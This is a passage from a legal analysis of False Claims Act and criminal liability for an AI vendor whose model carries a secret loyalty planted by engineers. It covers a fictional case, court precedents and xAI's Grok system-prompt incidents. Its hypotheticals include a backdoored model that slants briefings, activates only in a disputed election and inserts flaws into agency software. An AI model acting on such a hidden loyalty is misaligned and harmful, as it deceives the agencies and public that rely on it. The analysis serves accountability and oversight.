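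The case is harder if the vice-president wrongly believed that the vendor kept logs. An email in which executives rejected logging because they didn't want to know what it would reveal would be good evidence of deliberate ignorance. A young company that had simply never set up logs might only be negligent, which isn't enough for liability. The D.C. Circuit has equated reckless disregard with "aggravated gross negligence", which might cover such a company if its failure was extreme. *SuperValu* leaves it unclear whether that standard can apply to a risk nobody at the company recognized.

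Finally, suppose the chief executive ordered the loyalty. The company very likely has scienter through actual knowledge, even if the vice-president was innocent, because the FCA covers anyone who causes a false claim and the chief executive's knowledge would ordinarily count as the company's. The vendor might argue that the chief executive was betraying it too, but courts often reject that argument when the wrongdoer controls the company, since there may be no separate, innocent management to deceive. The personal liability of the chief executive and the engineers is a separate question.

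The chief executive's involvement, however, makes falsity harder to prove. If the chief executive may approve any change to the model, the vice-president's statement that it has no "unauthorized modifications" could be literally true, and the relator would have to argue that it was a misleading half-truth. An attestation that the model has no undisclosed objective would avoid this problem.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

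In 2025, xAI twice blamed unapproved changes for the behavior of its chatbot, Grok. Both changes were to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), not to the model's weights.

In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without approval because they thought it would help, and that the company had reversed it. If he is right about the motive, the adverse-interest exception would probably not apply, because the employee was trying to help xAI, however poor their judgment.

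In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on Musk's social network, X. xAI said someone had modified Grok without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't say who had made the change or why.

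In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A government buyer would have needed to know whether the person who changed the prompt could also change the model's weights or training data, and whether any government version used the same prompt or review system. The buyer would also have needed to know whether xAI had checked for earlier changes that nobody noticed, and what it had fixed after February, given that someone bypassed its controls again three months later. The public statements did not include this information.

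xAI's public statements don't show that it made a false attestation to the government. But the incidents show how a warning changes what a company can honestly certify. After February, an executive who knew what had happened would have needed evidence that the company had fixed the weakness before certifying that no employee could change the prompt without approval.

These alterations were also much easier to find than a loyalty in a model's weights would be. Users saw the results within hours or days, and an engineer could undo each change by editing text. GSA's seven-day notice rule would probably cover a similar change to a government model.

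### Is it safer not to look?

An audit can give a vendor the knowledge that makes it liable. MORSECORP faced this problem when it left its old score on record after a consultant reported a much lower one.

In January 2026, a bank agreed to pay about $7.7 million in a settlement over pandemic relief loans. According to Gibson Dunn, one of its branch managers had conspired to obtain loans for shell companies. The bank detected suspicious activity, investigated, and flagged some of the loans to the Small Business Administration. It then allegedly asked the government to forgive those loans anyway, along with others it hadn't investigated. The investigation would have protected the bank much better if the bank had stopped submitting the claims.

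What a company learns after the last payment can also matter, because the FCA covers "reverse" false claims, in which someone knowingly conceals or avoids an obligation to pay the government. In May 2026 a psychiatric hospital operator, its founder and two executives agreed to pay $32 million over allegations that the company had kept Medicare payments its own consultants had identified as overpayments. If the fictional vendor's auditors found the loyalty after the final invoice, the vendor could face similar liability for keeping quiet, though a court would first have to decide that it owed money back.

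A company also takes a risk by not looking, because Congress expected contractors to meet a "limited duty to inquire". A good compliance system helps in court, since evidence of reasonable checks makes recklessness harder to prove. O'Melveny advises companies to test and audit their AI before and after deployment. But the law treats managers who suppress a suspicion much more harshly than managers who never had one, so a company can benefit from not encouraging questions.

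The Justice Department's guidelines allow lower damages and penalties for companies that come forward, but the government must still recover its full loss. In January 2026 a home-health company paid $34 million and received credit for disclosing its conduct, cooperating and dismissing those responsible. A company can't know in advance how large the reduction will be.

Since November 2008, federal contractors have also had to tell the government when they have credible evidence of an FCA violation connected with a contract, as Mondaq's *DC Circuit's Civil False Claims Act Decision Provides Clarity for Government Contractors* explains. The duty lasts at least three years after final payment, and a knowing failure to disclose can lead to suspension or debarment. The Justice Department's guidelines don't treat disclosures required by law as cooperation, so a contractor may get less credit than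 it hoped.

The "credible evidence" standard gives a vendor room to delay disclosure. The vendor could tell itself that a strange audit result isn't evidence of a loyalty, or that a loyalty planted by rogue engineers isn't an FCA violation because the company didn't know about it. The second argument is most plausible in courts that don't attribute the engineers' knowledge to the company.

The attribution rule also affects the vendor's financial incentive to disclose. Suppose auditors find the loyalty just after the tenth invoice, and a court treats the full price as the government's loss, which is far from certain. If the engineers' knowledge counts as the vendor's, the first ten invoices, worth $25 million, were already knowingly false. Prompt disclosure could reduce damages from triple to double that amount, or $50 million. If the vendor stayed silent, sent the remaining invoices and later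 lost in court, it would owe three times $60 million, or $180 million. Ignoring penalties and the revenue from the later invoices, silence would look cheaper to managers who put the chance of being caught below about 28%.

If the engineers' knowledge doesn't count, the first ten invoices weren't knowingly false, and a vendor that stopped billing and disclosed at once might owe nothing for them under the FCA. Attributing the engineers' knowledge to the vendor gives it more reason to prevent sabotage, but also more reason to hide any it finds.

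The 30-day deadline for the reduced multiple makes this worse. If the engineers' knowledge counts as the company's, a plaintiff could argue that the 30 days began when the engineers planted the loyalty and ended long before any honest manager learned of it. Congress could fix this by having the 30 days begin when someone who wasn't involved in the wrongdoing learns of it.

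## Is a hidden loyalty material, and what are the damages?

A court would very probably find that a hidden loyalty is material, because no agency would knowingly pay for a model that served someone else. The damages are much harder to predict. In the fictional case, a vendor that lost could owe more than $180 million or less than $700,000, depending on what the court thought the model with the hidden loyalty was worth.

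### What makes a false statement material

The materiality test comes from the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), which concerned a clinic with unqualified staff. According to the complaint, a nurse who had no authority to prescribe drugs unsupervised gave one to Yarushka Rivera, a teenage patient, who reacted badly and later died of a seizure. The clinic's owner argued that it could be liable only for breaking rules that the government had expressly made conditions of payment. The Court rejected that limit and asked how the truth would have affected the government's decision to pay.

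The Court called this standard "demanding" and illustrated it with two examples. If the government buys health services and requires contractors to use American-made staplers, a clinic with foreign staplers doesn't commit fraud by not disclosing them, even if the government could lawfully refuse to pay. But if the government orders guns and forgets to specify that they must shoot, a seller of guns that don't shoot can't use the missing requirement as a defense.

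The table shows how the Court weighed different kinds of evidence, with an AI example for each.

| Evidence | Effect on materiality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The government called the requirement a condition of payment | Relevant, but not decisive | The contract describes training logs as "material to payment" |
| The vendor knows that the government consistently refuses to pay over such breaches | Supports it | The agency has rejected other vendors' invoices over missing logs |
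| The breach is minor | Rules it out | A log gives the wrong job title for one engineer |
| The government paid this claim in full, knowing of the breach | Very strong evidence against it | The agency confirmed a loyalty in May and paid May's invoice in full |
| The government regularly pays such claims, knowing of the breaches, and has signaled no change | Strong evidence against it | The agency has accepted incomplete logs for years |

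K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) reports that many federal appeals courts now weigh these factors together and also ask whether the requirement goes to the essence of the bargain. On remand, the First Circuit held that the relators in *Escobar* had alleged enough to proceed, according to Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016).

A disloyal model is much closer to the guns than to the staplers, because it resembles a gun secretly built never to fire at one particular person. The comparison also helps establish scienter, which requires that the defendant know the requirement matters to the government. The Supreme Court said that any reasonable person would realize a gun has to work, so a seller who failed to see this would be acting with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Even engineers who had never read the contract would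 have trouble claiming they didn't know that an agency would object to a secret loyalty.

The plaintiff must still show that the particular false statement was material. Suppose the vendor certified that only 14 people could change the training data, but a fifteenth had access for one afternoon and never used it. The statement is false, but a court might find the error immaterial, like the use of foreign staplers in Escobar. If the fifteenth person had planted the hidden loyalty that afternoon, the same error would be material, because an accurate access list might have led the agency to investigate before paying.

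### What a contract label adds

OMB's advice to call the unbiased AI principles material to payment gives plaintiffs some evidence, but a court would still examine whether the principles are in fact material. Otherwise, as the Supreme Court pointed out, an agency could require contractors to swear that they comply with every federal law, and any violation would then count as fraud.

Justice Thomas, who wrote *Escobar*, discussed materiality again in his concurrence in the Supreme Court case *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025). A contractor repairing two Philadelphia landmarks had lied about buying its paint supplies from a disadvantaged business. Its contracts ran to more than a thousand pages and stated that breaking the disadvantaged-business rules would be "a material breach". Thomas doubted that the lie was material, because the contracts were for bridge repairs and no one disputed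 the quality of the work. He also suggested that governments sometimes use contracts to pursue policy goals unrelated to the purchase.

No other justice joined that opinion, but an AI vendor sued over the unbiased AI principles could cite it to argue that the principles express a policy goal. The argument would be weak in a case about a secret loyalty, because a secret loyalty changes the model the agency is buying, whereas the lie about the paint supplier did not change the paint.

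An agency's conduct would usually be better evidence of materiality than the labels it puts on its requirements. In *Science Applications*, the trial judge relied on testimony from Nuclear Regulatory Commission and contractor staff that the conflict-of-interest rules were important and that the agency would have withheld payment if it had known of the conflicts. Tatel noted that the agency had also ordered the company to stop work after learning of the conflicts. An agency that buys AI and wants its logging rules to be treated as material should likewise refuse to pay when the logs are missing.

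### Did the agency accept the risk?

Vendors have one good argument on materiality. AI developers openly admit that no test can rule out hidden behavior, and agencies keep buying their models. A vendor could say that the agency knew any model might have a hidden loyalty and paid anyway, so the absence of one can't have been essential to the deal.

Under *Escobar*, payment counts against materiality when the government has "actual knowledge that certain requirements were violated". An agency that knows only that a model might be disloyal does not have that knowledge. It could still object to an actual violation, just as a bank that knows some tellers steal would still dismiss one it caught stealing.

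The argument does work against claims that the vendor hid the risk itself. If the vendor omitted only a warning that audits can miss a loyalty, the agency could hardly claim that the warning would have changed its decision, since it already knew about that limitation.

The vendor's position also improves if the agency learns of an actual loyalty and keeps paying. Suppose the agency's testers confirm the loyalty in May, but the agency pays in full through August because it has no other model approved for its classified network. The vendor would call those payments very strong evidence that the loyalty was immaterial. The agency could reply that it needed time to switch. That reply would be more convincing if the agency had objected in writing in May, held back part of the price and stopped using the model for sensitive work.

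A mere allegation is a harder case, and Georgia Tech's settlement left it undecided. An agency that has heard an unproven accusation doesn't clearly have "actual knowledge", and while a qui tam suit is under seal, the officials who approve invoices may not even have heard the accusation. Gibson Dunn reported that a bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would state in the state's false claims law that payment despite knowledge of fraud does not settle materiality. Such payment doesn't settle it under federal law either, but it weighs heavily against materiality.

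### How courts measure the government's loss

*Science Applications* is an especially useful precedent on damages because its facts resemble the sale of a disloyal model. Officials praised the company's advice, but the company allegedly had undisclosed conflicts of interest. The trial judge told jurors to ignore any value the agency had received. They set the loss from the false claims at $1,973,839.61, everything the agency had paid on them, but awarded $78 for breach of contract.

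Tatel rejected the instruction. He wrote that the aim of damages is to put the government in the position it would have been in if the claims had not been false. For goods and services, the loss is therefore the value of what the contractor promised minus the value of what it delivered. If nobody can determine what the promised product would have been worth, the court subtracts the value the government received from the price it paid.

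Under this approach, the government recovers the full price only if it proves that it received nothing of value. The court refused to presume that advice from a conflicted adviser is worthless. The government could try to persuade a new jury that the company's advice was worthless, and the company could respond with evidence that its work was good and that the agency had kept using it.

Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions show how a plaintiff might prove that a product had no value. In one, the government had hired TDC Management as an impartial ombudsman, and the court accepted that the program lost its value to the government once the company abandoned that role and hid its own interests. In another, the court held that the government might recover what it paid for components of a computer system's software that were supposedly "worthless on their own". A plaintiff in the fictional case would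 cite the TDC decision and argue that an adviser who secretly works for someone else has no value as an adviser.

In a suit at the other extreme, described in Justia's *Davis v. DC* (2012), the District of Columbia allegedly billed Medicaid for school services without keeping adequate records. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Confirms Broader Applicability of Net Loss Approach to FCA Damages*, the missing records didn't make the services less valuable, so the government had no damages and only penalties remained.

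A plaintiff may also seek the full price by arguing that the vendor won the contract by fraud. The Federal Bar Association (2012) traces this approach to *Longhi*, a 2009 Fifth Circuit case about a small business that misrepresented itself in a proposal for a research grant. The government recovered the entire grant because it had received no tangible benefit. But the court distinguished grants from ordinary purchases. When the government has received something useful, its value should be subtracted from the price, according to Vorys' *Measuring Damages In FCA Fraudulent Inducement Cases*. A false attestation in the fictional vendor's bid could therefore make all 24 invoices false without making the model worthless. If the $60 million had been a research grant, the government would have a much better chance of recovering all of it.

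### The fictional case in numbers

eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* lists the current penalty as $14,308 to $28,619 per violation, so the penalties for 24 invoices total $343,392 to $686,856. The table's figures apply if all 24 invoices were knowingly false.

| What the court finds | Loss | Loss tripled | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government proves no loss | $0 | $0 | $343,392 to $686,856 |
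| Part of the model's work was worthless | $18 million | $54 million | $54,343,392 to $54,686,856 |
| The model was worthless | $60 million | $180 million | $180,343,392 to $180,686,856 |

In the middle case, suppose 30% of the $60 million price was for intelligence briefings and 70% was for translations of published documents. The court finds the briefings worthless because nobody can tell which ones the model slanted. It finds the translations worth what the agency paid because staff could compare them with the originals. The loss is 30% of $60 million, or $18 million.

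The court subtracts the $42 million value of the translations from the price and then triples the difference, so the vendor would owe $54 million. If the court tripled the price before subtracting, the vendor would owe $138 million. Each million dollars of value the vendor can prove saves it three million, so both sides would spend heavily on expert witnesses.

The government must prove its damages by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely true than not. Penalties don't require a loss. But if no loss were proved, a relator who won without the government joining the case would receive at most 30% of the penalties, or about $206,000, which is a poor reward for years of litigation.

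The number of penalties depends on how the vendor bills. If it had sent an invoice every day for two years, the 730 penalties would total between $10.4 million and $20.9 million for the same model at the same price.

False statements can add penalties to those for false claims. The $577,500 in penalties in *Science Applications* works out to exactly $7,500 for each of the 60 false claims and 17 false statements the jury found. If a court counted the vice-president's attestation separately, the fictional vendor would owe a twenty-fifth penalty. If the vendor had instead signed a false affirmation with every invoice, it might owe 48 penalties.

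### Harm the model causes later

A disloyal model may cost the government much more than its purchase price. Suppose the fictional model also inserted flaws into an agency's network software, and the agency spent $200 million rebuilding the network. Under the U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020), the government recovers three times the damages it sustains "because of the act of that person". The government could argue that the false attestation led it to install the model, which then caused the $200 million loss.

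The vendor would reply that the relevant act is the false claim for payment, and that the correct measure is the difference in value between the promised model and the delivered one. *Science Applications* supports the vendor, because its formula compares the value of two products and leaves out what happened after delivery. The government could respond that the court's broader aim was to put the government where it would have been without the false claims, and that an agency that knew the truth would never have connected the model to its network. The vendor probably has the better argument, at least in the D.C. Circuit.

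The government could seek the rebuilding costs in a contract claim instead. It wouldn't have to prove scienter, but the damages wouldn't be tripled, and the contract might limit the vendor's liability. Some harms would fall outside both kinds of claim. For example, if a slanted briefing helped someone gain political power, the public might suffer enormously even though the government couldn't show a loss in dollars.

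### Fraud without a loss in criminal law

In *Kousisis*, the contractor finished the work to the Pennsylvania transportation department's satisfaction and made a gross profit of more than $20 million. It argued that it had not committed wire fraud, because the department got the repairs it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, ruling that a person who uses a material lie to obtain money can be guilty even without trying to cause an economic loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the victim's injury is having spent money in reliance on lies.

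A vendor that lied to win a contract could therefore face prosecution even if its model performed perfectly. The size of the loss can still affect the sentence. The appeals court in *Kousisis* upheld the convictions but threw out the trial court's loss calculation, according to the Federalist Society.

Wire fraud requires that money or property be an object of the scheme and not an "incidental byproduct", which matters for insiders who want power. A sales executive who lies to win a contract plainly wants the agency's money, but engineers who want their model inside a government network might argue that they cared about access and that the payments were incidental. Prosecutors could instead use the laws against conspiring to defraud the United States and lying to federal officials, which don't require a scheme to obtain money. The engineers' argument would not help them much in an FCA case,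 which doesn't require intent to defraud.

### A loyalty that never activates

Suppose a model's hidden loyalty would have appeared only during a disputed election, and none took place during the contract. The model did excellent work for the agency for two years. The loyalty would still be material, because materiality depends on how the truth would have affected the decision to pay, and the agency would have refused to pay for a model that would act against it in a disputed election.

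Damages would be much harder to prove. The vendor would cite *Davis* and argue that the agency received every answer it paid for. The government would cite *Science Applications*, where the court said that a jury could find that undisclosed conflicts had reduced the value of technically good advice. Similarly, a bank that learned its vault's builder had kept a secret key could complain that it would not have paid full price, even though the vault had protected its money.

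The contract's terms could decide which comparison is better. The company in *Science Applications* had promised advice free from potential bias, so biased advice was worth less than what it had promised. If the fictional contract required a model without hidden objectives, the dormant loyalty would make the model worth less than promised from the day it was delivered. A contract that required only accurate answers would help the vendor, because the agency received accurate answers.

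The government might also be unable to show whether the loyalty had ever activated. If the agency kept no record of the model's answers, nobody could check them for bias. This uncertainty would make a buyer value the model less, but the government would need an expert to estimate by how much.

### How long the government has to sue

The U.S. Code's *False claims procedure* gives a plaintiff six years from the violation to sue, or three years from when the responsible US official knew, or reasonably should have known, the important facts, whichever is later. The three-year rule cannot extend the deadline beyond ten years from the violation. Since 2019, relators have also been able to use the three-year rule when the government declines to join their case, according to Berg & Androphy's *Statute of Limitations for Qui Tam Suits*.

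Suppose the fictional vendor sent its invoices at the end of each month from January 2027 to December 2028.

| When the responsible official learns of the loyalty | Claims still open |
|---|---|
| June 2030 | All 24, if the suit begins by June 2033 |
| June 2034 | All 24, if the suit begins by January 2037 |
| Early January 2038 | The 12 invoices from 2028, worth $30 million |
| January 2039 | None |

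In the third row, the government would lose its claim on another invoice at the end of every month it waited. In the last row, the vendor would owe nothing under the FCA for these invoices, even if the evidence against it was overwhelming.

The three-year limit depends on what the official knew, not the relator. An engineer who saw suspicious data in 2027 and stayed silent until 2034 could still sue if the official hadn't learned of it. A long seal need not hurt the government, because if it later joins the suit, its own complaint about the same conduct is treated as filed on the same date as the relator's complaint.

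Agencies replace AI models often, so a dormant loyalty would rarely last ten years in a single model, but it could last that long if it passed from each model to its successor. Every false invoice for a successor would be a new violation with its own deadline for suing, so the government could sue over recent sales even after losing its claims for the original model. Evidence is likely to be lost before the deadline passes, so an agency could require the vendor to deposit a copy of every delivered version and its training records with an independent custodian for ten years.

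### Agreeing on the damages in advance

A liquidated-damages clause, in which the parties agree in advance on the amount owed for a particular breach, would avoid much of the argument over value. The fictional contract could require the vendor to pay $18 million (30% of the price) if an independent panel finds that someone at the company deliberately gave the model an undisclosed loyalty. The agency would not have to prove scienter or that the loyalty had caused any harm.

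This would be a big improvement over the no-loss case, where the vendor owes less than $700,000. But courts generally enforce such clauses only if the amount is a reasonable forecast of the loss, so an agency couldn't set it at $500 million just to deter vendors. The agreed sum normally replaces other damages for the same breach, which could prevent the agency from recovering the cost of rebuilding a network. An honest vendor might also charge more or refuse to sign, fearing that the panel would mistake a loyalty produced accidentally in training for a deliberate one.

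The clause would not bind a court in an FCA case, and the court would still have to determine the government's actual loss. The vendor's agreement to the $18 million figure could be useful evidence of that loss, and if the court accepted the figure, tripling it would produce the same $54 million as in the middle case. A contract that labeled the model worthless if disloyal would probably carry less weight, because the court in *Science Applications* rejected a similar presumption.

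Separate prices would be a simpler way to create evidence of value. The agency could pay $50 million for the model's work and $10 million for keeping its training secure and free of hidden loyalties. If the model turned out to have a hidden loyalty, the vendor could still argue that the work was good, but it would have trouble claiming that the agency received anything for the other $10 million.

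## Which executives and engineers can be held personally liable?

An engineer who secretly trains a loyalty into a model, or an executive who knowingly lies about it, can owe damages under the FCA and go to prison under criminal law. An executive who signs a false attestation in good faith has a strong defense against both kinds of liability. But investigators would probably question the signer first, because the signer's name is on the document, while the engineer may never have told the government anything.

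### Personal liability under the FCA

The FCA applies to "any person" who knowingly presents or causes a false claim, so the government can sue an employee with or without the company. The government regularly pursues owners and executives. In June 2026, according to Gibson Dunn, two contractors, their chief executive and their president agreed to pay $21.3 million over allegations that they had used small businesses as fronts to win contracts reserved for small businesses.

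Lower-ranking people can also owe large sums. In March 2026 a federal court entered a judgment of about $31 million against a salesman who had allegedly referred patients to a pharmacy in exchange for kickbacks. The judgment included roughly $16.3 million in triple damages and $14.7 million in penalties. The salesman had not responded to the government's motion.

Courts generally hold each FCA defendant liable for the whole of a loss that several defendants caused together. If a court found the fictional vendor's model worthless, each of the three engineers could owe the full $180 million, although the government could collect it only once. If the court did not attribute the engineers' knowledge to the vendor, the engineers might be the only ones liable. The government would then have a judgment that the engineers couldn't pay, and would need a contract claim to recover anything from the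 vendor.

### Which crimes could apply

Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt and usually must show a more culpable state of mind than the FCA requires. The table lists the main offenses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) gives the maximum prison terms for wire fraud, major fraud and audit obstruction.

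| Law | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| FCA (civil) | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | None |
| False statements to the government | Knowing and willful | 5 years |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | 20 years |
| Major fraud, for contracts of $1 million or more | Knowing, with intent to defraud | 10 years |
| Obstruction of a federal audit | Intent to deceive or defraud the government | 5 years |
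| Obstruction of an agency proceeding | Corrupt, meaning with an improper purpose | 5 years |
| Computer damage | Knowingly sending code or commands, with intent to cause unauthorized damage | 10 years for a first offense that causes serious harm |
| Making defective national-defense material | Willful, with intent to harm the national defense | 10 years |

The first six laws concern lies, concealment or fraud. The last two could cover corrupting the model, even if nobody signed anything about it.

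The computer-damage offense is part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute. Other parts of the CFAA punish people for entering systems or files they may not access, and these are hard to apply to insiders, who often have permission to use the systems. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. The Third Circuit read the statute similarly narrowly in a case about two employees who shared a spreadsheet of passwords, calling their conduct "workplace-policy infractions". The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in March 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026).

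The damage offense is more promising for prosecutors because it depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager had deleted more than 600 of his employer's backup files before quitting. He argued that deleting files was part of his job. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because nobody had authorized him to harm the system.

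The CFAA defines damage to include any impairment to the "integrity" of data or a program. A prosecutor could argue that the three engineers had permission to train the model but not to corrupt it. The engineers would reply that the model still worked and that the vendor paid them to change its weights. A case based on deletion is simpler. The housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG) reported that a jury convicted Sohaib Akhter on charges related to deleting US government data, for which he faced up to 21 years in prison.

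The defective-material offense is a form of sabotage, and it is unclear whether an AI model counts as national-defense material. Intent would be another obstacle to prosecution, because an engineer who wanted a model to help one politician might believe that this would strengthen the country's defense.

### Three cases against security managers

The case against Danielle Hillmer is the closest to a prosecution over an AI attestation, but the charges are still untested. She was a senior manager at a contractor that Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies as Accenture Federal Services. The contractor sold federal agencies a cloud platform, which the Army used for a payroll, pension and benefits system.

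In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Hillmer on two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 she falsely told assessors and the Army that the platform had the required security controls, and instructed others to hide the platform's true state during tests. One document allegedly described multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented". The indictment in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) also alleges that an employee had warned her repeatedly and that an outside firm had told her more than 100 controls and readiness requirements were not properly in place.

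On June 17, 2026, the court refused to order prosecutors to list every false statement they might rely on, partly because they had already identified the main documents. No plea or verdict seems to have been reported by early December. The law firm Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* interprets the indictment as a sign that the department will go beyond civil suits and charge individuals. That seems right, but an indictment does not establish that the law covers what Hillmer allegedly did, or that she did it. Hillmer also allegedly received warnings, which the fictional vice-president did not.

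Joseph Sullivan's case went further, because a jury convicted him and an appeals court upheld the verdict. Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company's data security after an earlier breach, and he testified to the FTC. In 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and other staff didn't tell the FTC about the hack (McKeown, 2025, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*). Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that recast the hack as security research. Sullivan then approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

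The jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. A judge sentenced him to three years of probation. His lawyers said the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cybersecurity incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025).

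Two parts of the appeals court's reasoning would matter in a case about a secret loyalty. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The court answered that Uber did, and that a person who willfully causes someone else to break the law can be punished as if they had broken it themselves. The court also held that Uber's later agreement with the hackers could not make their earlier access lawful. By the same logic, a chief executive who discovered the secret loyalty and decided to keep it could not undo a crime the engineers had already committed.

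The obstruction conviction depended on a pending federal proceeding that Sullivan knew about. A manager who hid a model's loyalty before any investigation began would not be guilty of that offense. Sullivan has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether jurors need a separate instruction about the link between a defendant's conduct and the proceeding. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference of June 25, 2026.

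In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over what the company had told investors. JD Supra's *The SEC Drops First-Ever Cybersecurity Lawsuit Against SolarWinds and its CISO* describes this as the first time the SEC had personally accused a chief information security officer of securities fraud. In July 2024 the trial judge dismissed most of the claims, leaving those about online statements on SolarWinds' security practices that Brown had approved before the company was hacked.

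The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle, but in November the SEC permanently dropped the case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the dismissal was "in the exercise of its discretion" and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

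No jury decided whether Brown had misled anyone, but the 2024 ruling gives plaintiffs some support for suing a person who approves a false public statement about security. An AI company's website could contain similar statements about its models. However, a statement that only investors relied on would not be enough for an FCA case.

### Did the engineer cause the false claim?

In the fictional case, the engineer may have signed nothing and sent no invoices. A plaintiff would have to show that the engineer caused the vendor's false claims. Courts often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in producing the false claim and whether the claim was a foreseeable result.

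*United States v. Bornstein* (1976) helps the plaintiff. A subcontractor sold falsely marked electron tubes to a company that built radio kits for the Army. The company billed the Army without knowing the tubes were falsely marked, and the subcontractor was liable for causing the company's false claims. The company would presumably have billed for its radio kits anyway, so the engineer could not escape liability merely by arguing that the vendor would have billed the agency with or without the loyalty.

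The engineer's better argument would be that they didn't know about the sale. Someone who corrupted a consumer chatbot in March might not have known that the vendor would sell it to an agency in August. An engineer who worked on the government version, or who knew that the vendor sold all its models to agencies, would have trouble making this argument. The case against an engineer who also knew about the attestation would be stronger still. If the vice-president asked the engineers whether anyone had modified the model and they said no, they helped produce the false statement.

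The label "tone improvements" could also be a false record. If the vendor attached its data log to the attestation, the engineer's lie reached the government even though someone else submitted the documents.

A court might impose only a few penalties. In *Bornstein*, the Supreme Court based the number of penalties on the subcontractor's three shipments, not the 35 invoices its customer sent. If the engineer corrupted the model in a single training run, a court might impose one penalty of at most $28,619, on top of triple damages.

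A criminal case would depend more on what the engineer knew. Under the rule in Sullivan's case, the engineer could be guilty of a false-statement offense if they willfully caused the innocent vice-president to make the false statement. That would be hard to prove if the engineer had never heard of the attestation. The computer-damage offense avoids that problem because it doesn't require a statement to anyone.

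### The signer, the silent colleague and the person the model serves

The vice-president signed in good faith, so they lack the state of mind that the FCA and the criminal laws in the table require. They could still spend years answering subpoenas and defending the inquiry they made before signing. Notes of whom they asked and what those people answered would be their best protection.

Their legal position would change if they learned of the loyalty and signed a later attestation anyway. Lying to investigators about the first attestation could also be a crime, even though that attestation was an honest mistake. For example, the vice-president might invent an interview with the engineers when asked what checks were made before signing.

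An employee who suspected wrongdoing and stayed silent has probably committed no crime. Misprision, which carries up to three years in prison, requires that a person know about a felony, fail to report it, and take some step to conceal it, so suspicion and silence are not enough. The contractor's duty to disclose credible evidence of fraud falls on the company, not on each employee.

The colleague's job could change this. Suppose they were the second person who had to approve each dataset, and they approved the "tone improvements" dataset without opening it because they feared what they would find. A plaintiff could argue that they had helped to create a false record through deliberate ignorance. An employee who only suspects a colleague can truthfully sign "I know of nobody who has trained this model to favor any person or group," so an agency that asks employees to sign individual statements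 should ask about suspicions too.

The principal, the person the model serves, might be innocent. For example, an admirer could make a model loyal to a politician who never asked for it. The politician would not be liable under the FCA merely for benefiting from that loyalty.

A principal who ordered the loyalty would be in a much worse position. If the principal and the engineers planned to get the model into an agency by hiding the loyalty, a false claim was a foreseeable part of the plan, and they could all be liable under the FCA as conspirators. Like the engineers, a principal who wanted only influence might have a defense to wire fraud, but that defense would not help against a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Proving that the principal gave the order would be harder, because a spoken request might leave no record outside the group.

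### Does personal liability make signers more careful?

The argument for personal liability is that executives who could lose their own money or freedom will ask questions that their company might prefer to avoid. CMMC's affirming official is one attempt to apply this argument. A more familiar one is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. A willfully false certification carries up to 20 years in prison. Many executives responded by requiring their subordinates to certify their own parts of the accounts, and an AI vendor's head of training could use the same approach.

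The threat is weaker than the maximum sentence suggests. In 2005, a jury acquitted HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under the Act's certification rules, although several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the accounting fraud. How much the signatures improved financial reporting is also hard to tell, because the same law created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls.

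Personal liability can also drive careful people away. JD Supra reports that the SolarWinds case made security executives fear personal liability for imperfect risk management. If a well-informed head of training refused to sign an attestation, the vendor could replace them with someone who knew less or was more willing to take risks.

Signers who stay may insist on narrower wording, such as "I am not aware of any unauthorized modification that my direct reports have identified." The agency learns little from that statement, but narrower wording can help the agency if the signer lists exactly which checks they made.

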